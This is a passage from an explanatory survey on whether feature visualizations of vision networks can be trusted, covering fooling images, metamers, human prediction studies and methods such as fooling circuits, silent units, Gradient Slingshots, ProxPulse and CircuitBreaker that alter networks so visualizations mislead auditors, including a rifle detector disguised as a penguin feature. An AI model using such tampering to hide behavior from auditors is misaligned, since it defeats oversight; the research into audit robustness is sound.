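They tried two ways of describing an image. In the pixel-by-pixel version, each pixel has its own numbers and mutates independently, so the search starts from static. In the pattern version, a small network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color. One mutation then alters the whole picture, and symmetry and repetition come easily. Visitors to a website had already bred pictures by hand with the pattern version, and AlexNet's classification often fit the name that the breeder had chosen. The method could therefore have produced recognizable pictures,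 but mostly it didn't:

| Network | Description of the image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even when it varied images pixel by pixel, the search found images for 45 ImageNet classes that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent, the usual method of feature visualization, also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the images it produced were unrecognizable.

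Confidence is not the same as activation, though. These classifiers turn the activations $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ of their output units into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A class gets a probability of about 99.4% if its unit has activation 12 and the other 999 units have 0, or if its unit has 22 and the others have 10. So an image can be classified with near certainty partly because it activates the other classes' units unusually weakly. AlexNet was harder to fool about dogs and cats. One explanation Nguyen and colleagues consider is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so an image that scores well for one also raises the scores of the others. A fooling image shows that the classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence, but not that the class unit is more active than it would be for a photograph.

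Many of the images also contained recognizable features of their class. The starfish image had orange on blue, the baseball had red stitching on white, and the remote control had a grid of buttons. The search favors features that distinguish a class from the other 999, and adding the rest of the object does not raise the score further. An image can therefore be a false positive for "baseball" while still being a correct example of "red stitching". When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it.

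Some of these cues carried over to other networks. A second ImageNet network with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same top class to about 64% of the images, although both networks were at least 99% confident in only about 6% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on only about one image in five.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns only to divide images among its classes. Training places a boundary between photographs of starfish and all other photographs, but the starfish side also contains a vast number of images unlike any photograph. A model that estimated how probable an image is could discount them.

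They also added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. For ImageNet, this reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for digits, fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference. The ImageNet success may be narrower than it looks, because the retrained network had learned the look of the drawing method and put 45 of 70 recognizable hand-bred pictures into the extra class.

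### One photograph with the activations of another

Fooling images look nothing like the training data, so it is not very surprising that classifiers handle them badly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, used images that look like ordinary photographs and targeted the network's internal layers instead of its output.

They took two photographs, a source and a guide, and changed the source very slightly until its activations in one layer resembled those of the guide. With $\phi_k(I)$ for the list of activations that image $I$ produces in layer $k$, they searched for

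$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

The condition keeps every pixel value within $\delta$ of its value in the source. $\delta$ was mostly 10 on a scale that runs to 255, a change that is hard to see. In one example, the source is a car and the guide is a dog. The result still looks like the same car, but its activation pattern is almost identical to that of the dog image.

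The main tests used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and targeted the layer just before the output. Across 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the network never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and it assigned it to the guide's class in 95% of pairs. The distance between the image's activations and the guide's fell to 12% of its original value on average. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors in that layer. On two statistical tests, the altered images' activations resembled those of real photographs close to the guide.

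Matching a whole layer is a stronger result than activating one feature, because it affects every feature in the layer at once. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$|v \cdot \phi(I_\alpha) - v \cdot \phi(I_g)| \le \|\phi(I_\alpha) - \phi(I_g)\|.$$

If the right-hand side is small, every feature of this form has nearly the same activation on the altered car as on the dog. The altered car is then a false positive for "dog face" and a false negative for "wheel". But the remaining distance isn't zero, so a feature whose activation varies only slightly from image to image could still distinguish them.

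The change builds up as the image passes through the network. Sabour and colleagues counted the units active for both the source and the altered image, and divided this by the number active for either. This overlap was 78% in the first convolutional layer, 60% in the third, 33% in the fifth and 12% in the target layer, so the early layers respond mostly as they do to the car. Standard adversarial images, optimized only to produce a wrong class, had an overlap of 39% in the target layer, so they change the network's activations much less.

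Sabour and colleagues could still move images toward their guides after replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. The remaining distance in the target layer was again 12% on average with random orthonormal weights, and 26% with ordinary random weights. Random weights contain no learned information about dogs or wheels, so at least part of the effect seems to come from the networks' architecture. However, the method often failed on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters unless the changes were large enough to see. Other networks misclassified about 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class.

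### Images matched to a photograph from noise

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses images that, unlike those of Sabour and colleagues, were not steered toward a wrong object. In color vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations in some layer of a network.

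Feather and colleagues made each image by recording a photograph's activations in one layer, then using gradient descent to adjust a white-noise image so that its activations in that layer moved toward the recorded ones. Because each layer depends only on earlier ones, a good match in one layer produces a match in all later layers. They counted a search as successful only if the activations matched far more closely than those of random image pairs and the network assigned both images to the same class.

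Many such images must exist, because late layers are smaller than the input. CaffeNet, for example, takes in 154,587 pixel values and has 4,096 units in the layer that Sabour and colleagues targeted. Around any image there are therefore at least 150,491 independent directions in which a tiny change leaves all 4,096 activations the same, to a first approximation. This count doesn't determine what the images look like. People also disregard many differences, which is why they can recognize a dog in different poses and lighting. If a network disregarded only differences that people also disregard, all its metamers would be recognizable.

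Participants saw an image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. In separate experiments, 22 people viewed metamers from five standard ImageNet networks and 21 people viewed metamers from five networks trained on larger datasets. People recognized metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance for the last layers, although the networks classified those metamers as reliably as the photographs. Many of the last-layer metamers look like noise. Participants' mistakes had no consistent pattern, so these images probably contained little that people could use to identify the category.

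Metamers test labels at ordinary activation levels, because they reproduce the activations of an ordinary photograph instead of maximizing a unit's activation. A defender of the label "feather" could dismiss an optimized donut on the grounds that labels describe normal activations and shouldn't be expected to hold at the extremes, but this objection doesn't apply to metamers. If a late unit labelled "dog" has activation 8 for a photograph of a dog, it also has activation of about 8 for a metamer of that photograph in which people can't find a dog. However, the participants named whole objects, and an image that nobody recognizes as a dog might still contain something like fur, so the experiments bear more directly on "dog" than on "fur".

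Feather and colleagues looked for the cause by changing how the networks were trained. Training without class labels didn't solve the problem, and neither did training on images altered to make networks rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes chosen to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognize. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. Even with adversarial training, metamers from the late layers never became as recognizable as photographs.

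Feather and colleagues also tried adding a roughness penalty to the image search without changing the network, as is common in feature visualization. The metamers of a standard AlexNet became more recognizable, but less so than those of an adversarially trained one. The researchers avoided such penalties in their main experiments because penalties hide how far a network's responses diverge from human perception. Likewise, if a feature visualization is readable only with the penalty, the unit also responds to something the penalty removed.

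Much of the divergence is specific to each network. Other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50. Across all the networks, the metamers that people recognized best were also the ones that other networks recognized best. A metamer that activates a unit in one network without showing the labelled concept may therefore not activate a unit with the same label in another network. The experiments also don't measure what share of all matching images is unrecognizable, because gradient descent from noise doesn't sample those images evenly.

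### Comparing visualizations with photographs layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested feature visualizations made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues on an unaltered Inception-V1. In their rigged network, photographs and synthetic images reach the same unit by separate routes, so they looked for signs of separate routes in the unaltered one. They used output units, whose intended concepts are known. The cat unit, for example, is supposed to respond to cats.

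Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For each of two images, it ranks the activations in a layer from lowest to highest and then correlates the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In every layer, Geirhos and colleagues computed it for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for photographs paired with the visualization of their own class. Two photographs of cats share features such as paws, so their correlation is a realistic ceiling, and a cat paired with an airplane gives the floor. On a scale where the ceiling is 1 and the floor is 0, the visualization's score is

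$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose that in some layer the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and the cat visualization. The score is then $0.02/0.20 = 0.1$, so the visualization is barely closer to cat photographs than an airplane photograph is.

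Averaged over classes, the scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in low-level detail, but expect it to share the parts and more complex patterns that later layers detect.

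A unit's label can still be correct if an optimized image activates the unit through a different path than photographs do. A line drawing of a cat shares little texture with a photograph of one and would probably produce quite different activations in many early layers, yet "cat" fits both. But people who see eyes and fur in a visualization often infer that photographs activate the unit through the same eye and fur detectors, and the experiment undermines that inference. If the optimized image produces earlier-layer activations no more similar to those from cat photographs than an airplane photograph does, the inference needs separate evidence.

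The score has a weakness too, because it treats all the units in a layer alike. If cats often sit on lawns, grass will make cat photographs more similar to one another and so raise the ceiling, even if the cat unit doesn't use grass. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) show an example in the network ResNet50. A photograph that activated an ear-detecting unit also strongly activated a background channel in an earlier layer, but only the ear contributed to the unit's activation. Weighting each earlier unit by its contribution would test more fairly whether the two kinds of image take the same path. This might give higher scores or confirm the low ones.

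High scores would also be inconclusive. Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. In the late layers, the altered car with Max's activations from the earlier experiments would presumably score well against photographs of dogs, and so would a metamer of a dog photograph, although neither looks like a dog. The rise in the last third of Inception-V1 may also result partly from the search, since the output unit can become very active only if the layers just before it supply the right input.

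### Predicting activations from reference images

Someone labelling a unit mainly needs a visualization to help predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether visualizations do this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either visualizations or photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose the one they thought would activate it strongly.

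Ten participants were right 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Photographs also made them more confident and, on correct answers, about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger gap, with 72% for visualizations and 91% for photographs. When participants saw a single reference image, the scores were 64% for visualizations and 73% for photographs. People familiar with these networks did no better than others, and participants did not score significantly higher on units chosen for their clear visualizations than on random ones.

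The visualizations were clearly informative, whatever path they take through the network. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 82% correct with visualizations means they knew it in 64% of trials, and 92% correct with photographs means they knew it in 84%. However, photographs had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly for predicting behavior on natural inputs, which is reasonable for most labels. But since none of the test images was synthetic, we can't tell from the experiment which kind of reference better predicts a unit's response to an unusual input.

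Olah and colleagues hoped that optimization would show what causes a unit to activate, such as a dog's eyes rather than the rest of its face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that a person who knows the cause should be able to predict how the unit responds when part of a photograph is missing.

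The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with its average color. They tried every position and kept the copies with the highest and lowest remaining activation. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Depending on the condition, they also saw visualizations, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or nothing else. The researchers recruited 323 people online and used 50 who passed their quality checks for each condition.

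| Experiment | Visualizations | Photographs or other references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, experiment 1 | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, experiment 2, nine high and nine low | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues, experiment 2, one high | 64% | 73% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Visualizations improved accuracy by about seven percentage points over no references, and every other kind of reference did about as well. Without any references, always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible scored 63%, and so did always choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied part of the picture. Participants' carelessness probably does not explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better.

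Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that visualizations help people understand causes better than photographs do. Their result is weaker evidence that the visualizations lack this information, because a fixed square may cover only part of what matters and the two copies sometimes differed little in activation. Accuracy tended to rise with this difference and varied greatly between units. The task was easy for one unit with a yellow and black pattern, but for many others people did little better than guess. Both studies also used a single network and the 2017 visualization method, so another method might do better.

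### Visualizations closer to photographs

Recent work often still uses the 2017 additions. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization to the SAE latents of vision networks, with random transformations and penalties for large pixel values and sharp differences between neighboring pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimizes images for directions trained to detect a concept such as "cat" or "pool table". The search often produces speckle, but adding random transformations produces images with exaggerated features of the intended concept. Both kinds of image can therefore activate the same direction, so speckle that activates a feature doesn't show that the feature fails to respond to its concept.

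Other methods restrict the search more tightly. MACO, which many researchers regard as the best method before VITAL, sets each wave in the image to its strength in a typical photograph and changes only the waves' positions. Görgün and colleagues found that MACO's images still repeat the same pattern on large modern networks. They attribute this to maximization, since each additional copy of a pattern can increase the activation.

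VITAL therefore makes an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. The references are either random photographs from a class or the patches that most activate an inner unit. To compare two distributions, the method sorts both lists of activations and matches values of equal rank. If a channel has activations 3, 1 and 2 at three positions in the new image, and 10, 30 and 20 in the reference, the targets for the three positions are 30, 10 and 20. The search then reduces the squared differences from these targets. The targets determine how much of the image should activate the channel strongly, but not where. Many copies of a dog's ear would produce too many high values and so increase the differences, unless the photographs have many copies too. For inner units, VITAL multiplies each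 activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit, which keeps out coincidental background such as grass.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three older methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report that its images are easier for people to understand, though it still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL should do well on the layer-by-layer check of Geirhos and colleagues, but mostly because it optimizes something very similar to what the check measures. Borowski and colleagues tested whether images help people predict activations, which is different from whether the images are easy to understand. Because VITAL imitates the top natural examples, it is poorly suited to finding inputs that contradict them. If a unit responds to feathers in photographs and also to a synthetic donut, a method that starts from the feather photographs is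 likely to show only feathers.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat closeness to natural images and strength of activation as two goals to balance. They criticize lists of top examples as well as optimized images, because a small change in the cutoff for a "top" example can replace many of the examples and seem to change what the feature means. Instead of a single best image, they look for a distribution $q$ of images with a required average activation that departs as little as possible from the distribution $p$ of natural images. With $s(x)$ for the feature's activation on image $x$, the solution is

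$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly activation counts. At 0 the method returns ordinary images, and higher values favor images that activate the feature.

A small made-up example shows what this does to a false positive. Suppose 99% of natural images lack the concept and have activation 0, while 1% contain it and have activation 3. A synthetic pattern without the concept has activation 10, but its natural probability is one in a trillion. The formula then gives these shares:

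| $\beta$ | Images without the concept | Images with the concept | Synthetic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 83% | 17% | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.01% |
| 4 | Almost 0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

For the same feature, the samples would support the label at $\beta = 2$ and contradict it at $\beta = 4$. A method that stays near natural images rarely produces such patterns, but the feature responds to them just as strongly.

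Zhou and colleagues generate images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into realistic images step by step, and use the feature's activation to guide each step. They apply this to features of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and report that the samples look natural and are faithful to the features. But a realistic image with whiskers will probably also contain a cat, even if the feature responds only to whiskers. Running the image through DINOv3 would confirm that it activates the feature, but someone would still have to remove the whiskers and measure again to learn whether the cat matters.

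## Networks altered so that feature visualizations mislead

When researchers alter a network to make its feature visualizations misleading, they know how far a unit's optimized image departs from the unit's behavior on photographs because they built in the difference, whereas nobody knows this in advance for an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test data.

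Misleading visualizations are a practical concern in audits. Geirhos and colleagues consider a startup that wants to hide something its network does from a regulator, who plans to inspect the network's units with a standard visualization method. The startup can change anything about the network, but it cannot control the regulator's settings or the random image from which each search starts.

### A switch between photographs and synthetic images

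Their fooling circuit, which produces the feather unit with its donut, has six units. Two of them already exist in the network: $F$, which responds to feathers, and $D$, which responds to donuts. The researchers add $E$, a small classifier that looks at the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. Two gates, $B$ and $C$, pass on or block the activations of $D$ and $F$, and a new output unit $A$ adds up whatever gets through:

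$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

Each letter stands for the activation of that unit, and $k$ is a constant at least as large as any activation of $D$ or $F$. With $k = 100$ and made-up activations, the circuit works like this:

| Input | $D$ (donut) | $F$ (feather) | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 12 | 1 | max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 | max(0, 12 + 100 − 100) = 12 | 12 |
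| Image from a visualization search | 30 | 2 | 0 | max(0, 30 − 0) = 30 | max(0, 2 + 0 − 100) = 0 | 30 |

$A$ copies the feather unit for the photograph and the donut unit during the search. A closed gate also has no gradient, because a slight change to the image leaves it at zero. A search to increase $A$ therefore takes the same steps as a search to increase $D$ and ends at the same donut. A photograph of a donut hardly activates $A$, because gate $B$ stays closed for every photograph.

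The manipulation depends on the classifier $E$ distinguishing photographs from the images produced during a search. This is easy because a search starts from noise and ends at an image with the typical look of a feature visualization, and none of the images in between resemble a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues trained $E$ on ImageNet photographs and 472,500 synthetic images, many of them from unfinished searches. Its accuracy was 99.49% on held-out images, including visualizations of units not used in training. They also proved that if photographs and the images along a search never overlap, some network behaves exactly like $F$ on the photographs and exactly like $D$ on the search images.

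They then gave every output unit of Inception-V1 its own copy of the circuit, so that each unit showed the visualization of the unit 100 places away. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the classifier misclassifies a few photographs as synthetic images and routes them along the wrong path. For the Mona Lisa, they replaced the donut unit with a new unit whose single filter covers the whole image and contains the painting.

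The altered network also behaves normally on photographs unlike those in ImageNet. It gave the same answer as the original for 98.62% of images in a collection of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. The trick does not rely on one particular way of making visualizations. When the researchers switched off the random shifts, rotations and changes of size, the visualizations looked quite different, but the classifier recognized them just as accurately. It also recognized visualizations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network not used in its training, with 99.19% accuracy.

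An auditor who reads the network's architecture would notice an extra classifier attached to the input. Geirhos and colleagues concede that a specific trick is easy to detect once it is known, but they expect new tricks to follow, as happened with adversarial examples. The circuit was mainly a proof of concept and prompted their layer-by-layer comparison in an unaltered network.

### Units that stay silent on photographs

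Their other method needs no classifier. An optimized image tends to activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so a threshold just above the highest activation on photographs can usually separate the two.

Geirhos and colleagues gave each unit in one layer of a ResNet-50 a companion and added the companion's activation to the unit's own. The companion's filter mixes the original filter with a much stronger pattern that the researchers chose. Suppose this mixed filter never outputs more than 10 on a photograph. If the companion subtracts 10 and replaces negative results with zero, it adds nothing on any photograph. A feature visualization search starts by raising the original unit's activation, which also raises the mixed filter's output because that filter includes the original. Once the output reaches 60, the companion adds 50, and from then on the search mostly follows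 the chosen pattern.

All 512 channels of the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations. The network's accuracy did not change, and neither did its answers on 15,878 photographs from two other datasets. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise made no difference. The method also worked on an earlier layer and on several layers at once.

In the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues, two functions share their extremes and differ in between, whereas a unit with a silent companion matches the original on every photograph tested and differs only near its maximum activation. A viewer who has only photographs therefore can't tell the two units apart.

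The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was harder to alter because its visualizations and photographs produce more similar activations, and some units respond more strongly to a photograph than to the optimized image. The researchers had to lower the threshold so that a few photographs crossed it, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%. However, the method depends on visualizations activating units more strongly than photographs do, and this difference is mostly absent in some networks.

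### Reshaping only the path of the search

Both of these alterations add parts to the network, which an auditor who knows what a standard ResNet-50 looks like could spot. Bareeva and colleagues therefore designed a method, Gradient Slingshots, that leaves the architecture unchanged. It relies on visualization searches being predictable. Standard software always starts from weak random noise around the same average image, so someone who knows this and has chosen a target picture can tell roughly which images a search would pass through on a straight route from the start to the target. Photographs lie elsewhere, so the method can change the feature's response along this route while keeping its response to photographs the same.

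Along the route, Bareeva and colleagues want the feature to be a smooth hill with its top at the target. With $q$ for the image's wave strengths and $q_t$ for those of the target, the altered feature is

$$f^*(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|q_t - q\|^2,$$

where $C$ is the height of the hill and $\gamma$ sets its steepness. The gradient at any point on this hill is $\gamma(q_t - q)$, which points straight at the target. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\epsilon$ therefore gives

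$$q^{(i+1)} - q_t = (1 - \epsilon\gamma)\,(q^{(i)} - q_t).$$

If $\epsilon\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the target by the same factor, $1 - \epsilon\gamma$. With a factor of 0.9, about 0.5% of the distance ($0.9^{50}$) remains after 50 steps. The proof covers plain gradient ascent without random shifts and rotations, though the method also worked in experiments that used them.

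This argument doesn't depend on the height $C$. Gradient ascent follows the local slope, so it can miss a higher peak elsewhere. The feature might therefore be more active for some photographs than for the picture the search returns as its strongest input. Silent units, by contrast, produce extremely high activation on the search's result.

To produce the hill, Bareeva and colleagues train the network further so that the feature has the right slope or height on images sampled from the route, while all the activations in its layer stay close to their original values on photographs. They demonstrate this on a small network that separates two groups of points on a plane. All the data lie within 5 units of the origin, while the route runs from (15, −20) to (20, −10). After the extra training, the network has a hill along the route and nearly the same activations as before at the data points.

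In a ResNet-50, they changed the visualization of the "wolf spider" output unit into a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. This lowered the network's accuracy from 76.13% to 75.13%. They measured similarity to the target picture with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions as comparable lists of numbers. Identical pictures would score 1. The original spider visualization scored 0.53, and the new one scored 0.69. The new visualization has the Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the composition of the photograph. The visualizations of the ten other output units they checked hardly changed. When they altered those ten units in turn, the method worked about as well as it had for the spider unit.

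They also checked whether the unit still detects wolf spiders by measuring its AUROC, the probability that a random photograph with a wolf spider activates the unit more than a random photograph without one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The unit's AUROC was 1.00 both before and after the network was altered.

Wider networks can be altered to produce misleading visualizations with less loss of accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues altered 16 small image classifiers so that the visualization of the "cat" unit became a goldfish. The narrowest networks lost between 30 and 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5 and mostly produced better images of the goldfish. The choice of target image also affects how well the alteration works. For a unit that detects gondolas, the most successful target was a bird on water whose outline resembles a gondola, perhaps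 because the unit already responded to that shape.

Their most realistic case is a weapon detector with a serious flaw. It consists of CLIP and a small classifier trained on data in which every assault rifle had the label "non-weapon". An auditor who found the direction for assault rifles inside CLIP, and then saw that it pushes the detector towards "non-weapon", would discover the problem. Bareeva and colleagues changed that direction's visualization into a gentoo penguin:

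| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the visualization to the penguin picture | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| AUROC of the feature for assault rifles | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of the feature for gentoo penguins | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Assault rifles classified as non-weapons | 100% | 100% |
| Other weapons classified as weapons | 99.30% | 98.04% |

The feature detects rifles as well as before, and the detector still lets all of them through. An auditor who relied only on the visualization would mistake the feature for a harmless penguin detector. The alteration did slightly change how the feature responds to photographs. The rise from 0.50 to 0.62 means that penguins now activate it somewhat more than other images do.

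### Comparing visualizations with natural examples

Bareeva and colleagues suggest also looking at the natural examples with the highest activation as a simple defense. Their alteration is designed to preserve activations on photographs, so those examples should still show what the feature responds to. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of photographs in the top 100 both before and after the alteration by the number in either list. The overlap was 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the spider unit, so about 91 and 72 of the 100 photographs stayed in the list. No penguin appeared in the rifle feature's top 100.

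An auditor normally has only the altered network, so they can't compute this overlap, but they can notice that the photographs show rifles while the visualization shows a penguin. This mismatch needs explaining but doesn't prove tampering, because unaltered networks also have visualizations that look nothing like their top photographs. It also matters to look at many examples, because the spider unit's top photograph became a Dalmatian, and checking only that one would have seemed to confirm the misleading visualization. In some of the other experiments the top nine photographs changed a great deal, but a broader sample often revealed the original concept. If the auditor's dataset contains no rifles, its top examples can't reveal a rifle detector.

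The defense also depends on nobody having altered the feature's response to photographs. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) altered such responses by training AlexNet further, so that the top natural examples changed for every channel of a layer at once while the network's outputs stayed almost the same. Doing this to a single channel would have been trivial, because they could have switched it off and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. A whole layer is harder, because the information the network needs has to pass through it.

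In one version, the researchers altered the network to reduce each channel's activation on the ten photographs that had activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, photographs of other things became the strongest activators, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. The same kind of change appeared in photographs not used for the alteration, so the network had not just memorized which images to suppress. Early layers, which detect edges and colors that later layers depend on, were much harder to change.

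In another version, Nanfack and colleagues altered the network to raise its activations for 100 photographs of goldfish. Many channels in the last convolutional layer then had several goldfish among the ten photographs that activated them most strongly, and some had only goldfish. The researchers also ranked a large set of photographs by activation before and after the alteration. The two rankings had an average Kendall correlation (the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch) of 0.654, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. The channels had therefore not simply become goldfish detectors. The alteration mostly affected a few images at the top, which people look at when they write a label.

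The optimized images of these channels hardly changed. One still suggested cats, although most of the channel's top photographs were goldfish. An auditor who compared the two would notice the conflict but might wrongly trust the photographs. Nanfack and colleagues warn against concluding that optimized images are more robust evidence, since they did not try to change those images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that silent units could have a similar effect on photographs if the threshold were low enough for the most strongly activating photographs to cross it.

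The same method can make a biased network look fairer. Nanfack and colleagues selected 200 units that seemed to respond to people and trained the network so that photographs of men and women activated them about equally. For one unit, the balance between men and women in the 30 photographs that activated it most almost doubled. However, the network's decisions hardly changed. The gap between the rates at which AlexNet recognized male and female baseball players fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

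### Changing both kinds of evidence at once

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) presents ProxPulse, an alteration that can make photographs and visualizations mislead in the same way, so an auditor can't rely on agreement between them. ProxPulse raises a channel's activation for a few chosen target photographs and for everything in a small region around them. Similar photographs in the dataset then rank among those that activate the channel most, and a search by gradient ascent tends to end in that region too. Unlike Gradient Slingshots, ProxPulse doesn't build a route from the starting noise to the target, so the search isn't guaranteed to reach it.

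In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, it usually did. Most channels ended up with the same top photographs and the same optimized image, which makes the whole layer uninformative to anyone who relies on either. Accuracy fell by about half a point. The five alterations compare as follows:

| Alteration | Network | Accuracy | Optimized images | Top natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | Inception-V1 | 69.1% to 68.7% | Different | Nearly the same by design |
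| Silent units | ResNet-50 | No change | Different | The same by design |
| Gradient Slingshots | ResNet-50 | 76.1% to 75.1% | Different | Mostly the same |
| Pushing up goldfish | AlexNet | About 56.5% to 56.3% | Nearly the same | Different in many channels |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet | About 56.5% to 56.0% | Different | Different |

It is less clear how well ProxPulse works elsewhere. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky report success on an early layer of a ResNet-50, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point. Bareeva and colleagues used it to try to make the visualization of a ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output unit resemble the Dalmatian. Accuracy fell to 69% in one attempt and 59% in another, and the visualization came no closer to the Dalmatian than the original. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Bareeva and colleagues were comparing ProxPulse with their own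 method and tested it on an output unit rather than a layer of early channels.

A more thorough inspection can find traces of ProxPulse. Nanfack and colleagues estimated how much each small filter in the earlier layers contributes to a channel, then removed the least important ones, leaving a simplified network, or circuit, that approximately reproduces the channel's behavior. In the example they show, keeping 30% of the filters removed nearly all of the added pattern from the optimized image, which again looked much like the original. The alteration had apparently used parts of the network that contribute little on ordinary photographs. Across ten randomly chosen channels, the ranking of filters by importance was also close to the ranking before the alteration.

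A further alteration, CircuitBreaker, counters the pruning check. It keeps a channel's visualization and activations roughly the same but changes which earlier filters appear most important to the channel. Someone who used pruning to explain the channel would then get a different but equally plausible circuit. CircuitBreaker worked on AlexNet without a noticeable loss of accuracy, although it became less effective when the researchers altered several circuits together.

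### Anomalies that nobody tried to hide

All of these alterations deliberately target the evidence that an auditor uses. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested whether visualizations would reveal an unusual network that nobody had tried to disguise. They compared each of 24 ResNet-50 networks with known peculiarities with 12 normal ones that differed only in the random seed used for training.

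Of the five methods they tested, four highlight the parts of an input image that influenced the network's output. Only one, Caricatures, is a form of feature visualization. It records an image $x$'s activations $g(x)$ in some layer, then searches for another image $x'$ that maximizes $g(x) \cdot g(x')$. This visualizes the direction of the original image's activations, which exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in that image.

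Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures of 50 photographs in seven layers. For each network, they divided the average distance between its caricatures and the normal ones by the average distance among the normal ones. A network counted as detected if its score was higher than that of every normal network. Caricatures gave these results:

| What was unusual about the network | Networks | Detected |
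|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the training images | 3 | 3 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 6 |
| Training images with altered textures | 1 | 1 |
| A backdoor (a small pattern that triggers wrong answers) | 6 | 6 |
| The class number printed on some training images | 4 | 1 |
| Blurred faces in the training images | 1 | 0 |
| No training images of one class | 3 | 0 |

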